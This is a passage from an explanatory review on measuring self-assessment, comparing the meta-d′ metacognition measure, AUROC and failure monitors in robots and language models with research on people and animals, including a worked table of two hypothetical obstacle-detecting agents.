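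Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, compared the measured and self-rated intelligence of 929 people. After accounting for these statistical causes, they found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) ran large replications of the original tests and reached a different conclusion. Their data were best explained by assuming that low scorers were also worse at telling which of their answers were right. So the statistical causes explain much of the gap, but they don't rule out a smaller real effect. Valiente and Pilly cite this research as evidence that self-assessment improves with skill, but this is less certain than they suggest.

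### Separating self-knowledge from skill

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A Signal Detection Theoretic Approach for Estimating Metacognitive Sensitivity from Confidence Ratings*, introduced a measure called meta-d′ for separating these abilities. It builds on d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures skill at telling two things apart, such as obstacles and clear ground:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

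Here the hit rate is the share of obstacles that the agent reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clear ground that it reports as an obstacle. The function $z$ converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.

Meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates the agent's right answers from its wrong ones, on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that an ideal agent, whose confidence reflects all the evidence behind its answer, would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ shows how much of the available evidence the real agent's confidence reflects. A ratio of 1 matches the ideal, and a lower ratio means some information is lost. A ratio above 1 is possible if confidence draws on extra information, such as readings from a second sensor.

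Suppose two agents each look at 1,000 scenes, half of which contain an obstacle. They judge whether each scene contains one and label every answer "sure" or "unsure". The two agents are equally accurate and answer "sure" equally often.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 841 | 841 |
| Sure and right | 500 | 472 |
| Sure and wrong | 23 | 51 |
| d′ | 2 | 2 |
| meta-d′ | 2 | 1 |
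| Ratio | 1 | 0.5 |

If each agent handed a person the 477 answers it was unsure about, A would leave 23 errors uncorrected and B would leave 51, a difference that doesn't show up in accuracy or average confidence.

AUROC measures how well scores rank failures above successes. With finer confidence ratings that follow the same model, it would be about 0.80 for A and 0.66 for B, because A's confidence is more informative. But AUROC also depends on skill. Consider a third agent with a d′ of 1 that uses all the information it has to judge its own errors. It would be right only 69% of the time, and its AUROC would also be about 0.66. B is better at the task but doesn't use all its information to judge its errors. Their AUROCs are nearly the same, but the ratio is 0.5 for B and 1 for the third agent.

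Meta-d′ does not measure calibration. If an agent halved all its stated confidences, its meta-d′ would stay the same, because the order of its ratings would not change. The ratio meta-d′/d′ also doesn't perfectly separate skill from self-knowledge. Rahnev (2025), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Current Methods for Measuring Metacognition*, found that no existing measure is completely independent of factors such as task performance and general confidence.

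### Comparing machines with people and animals

Meta-d′ would suit a robot's obstacle detector, which makes a yes-or-no decision that researchers can check. It doesn't directly fit a task such as folding a towel, where success or failure is not a choice between two stimuli. The published tests of FIPER, SAFE, ReAP and VLAConf use measures such as AUROC, balanced accuracy and calibration error. These tests didn't include people or animals assessing themselves on the same task, so they don't directly compare robots with either.

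Research on other neural networks overlaps more with the work on humans and animals. In *Natural Statistics Support a Rational Account of Confidence Biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained a network to classify images and predict whether its answers were correct. The network reproduced several known mismatches between human accuracy and confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted the approach of animal experiments to language models. He tested whether the models could use their confidence in a game, for instance by passing a question to a teammate, rather than asking them how confident they were. Recent models showed a limited ability to do this. Neither study involved a robot acting in the physical world.

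People also assess more than their chance of completing the current task. Kasmarik and colleagues (2024), in *Competence Awareness for Humans and Machines*, reviewed research in machine learning and psychology and concluded that current algorithms lack the range and complexity of human self-assessment. They also discuss competence motivation, the drive to become better at dealing with one's surroundings. A child who can almost ride a bicycle may keep practising because success seems close. A delivery robot that predicts it will fail to open a door usually stops or asks for help, but doesn't then practise opening doors.

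Some robots do use self-assessment this way. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) developed a method for a robot to choose the practice goals on which its competence is improving fastest. Such systems are separate from most of the monitors used to decide when a robot should stop or hand over.

People's ability to assess themselves also develops with age. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* notes that many metacognitive abilities appear only towards the end of the preschool years. Weil, Fleming and colleagues (2013) found that people's ability to judge their own perceptual decisions kept improving during adolescence. A robot's monitor, by contrast, usually stays the same until its developers retrain it.
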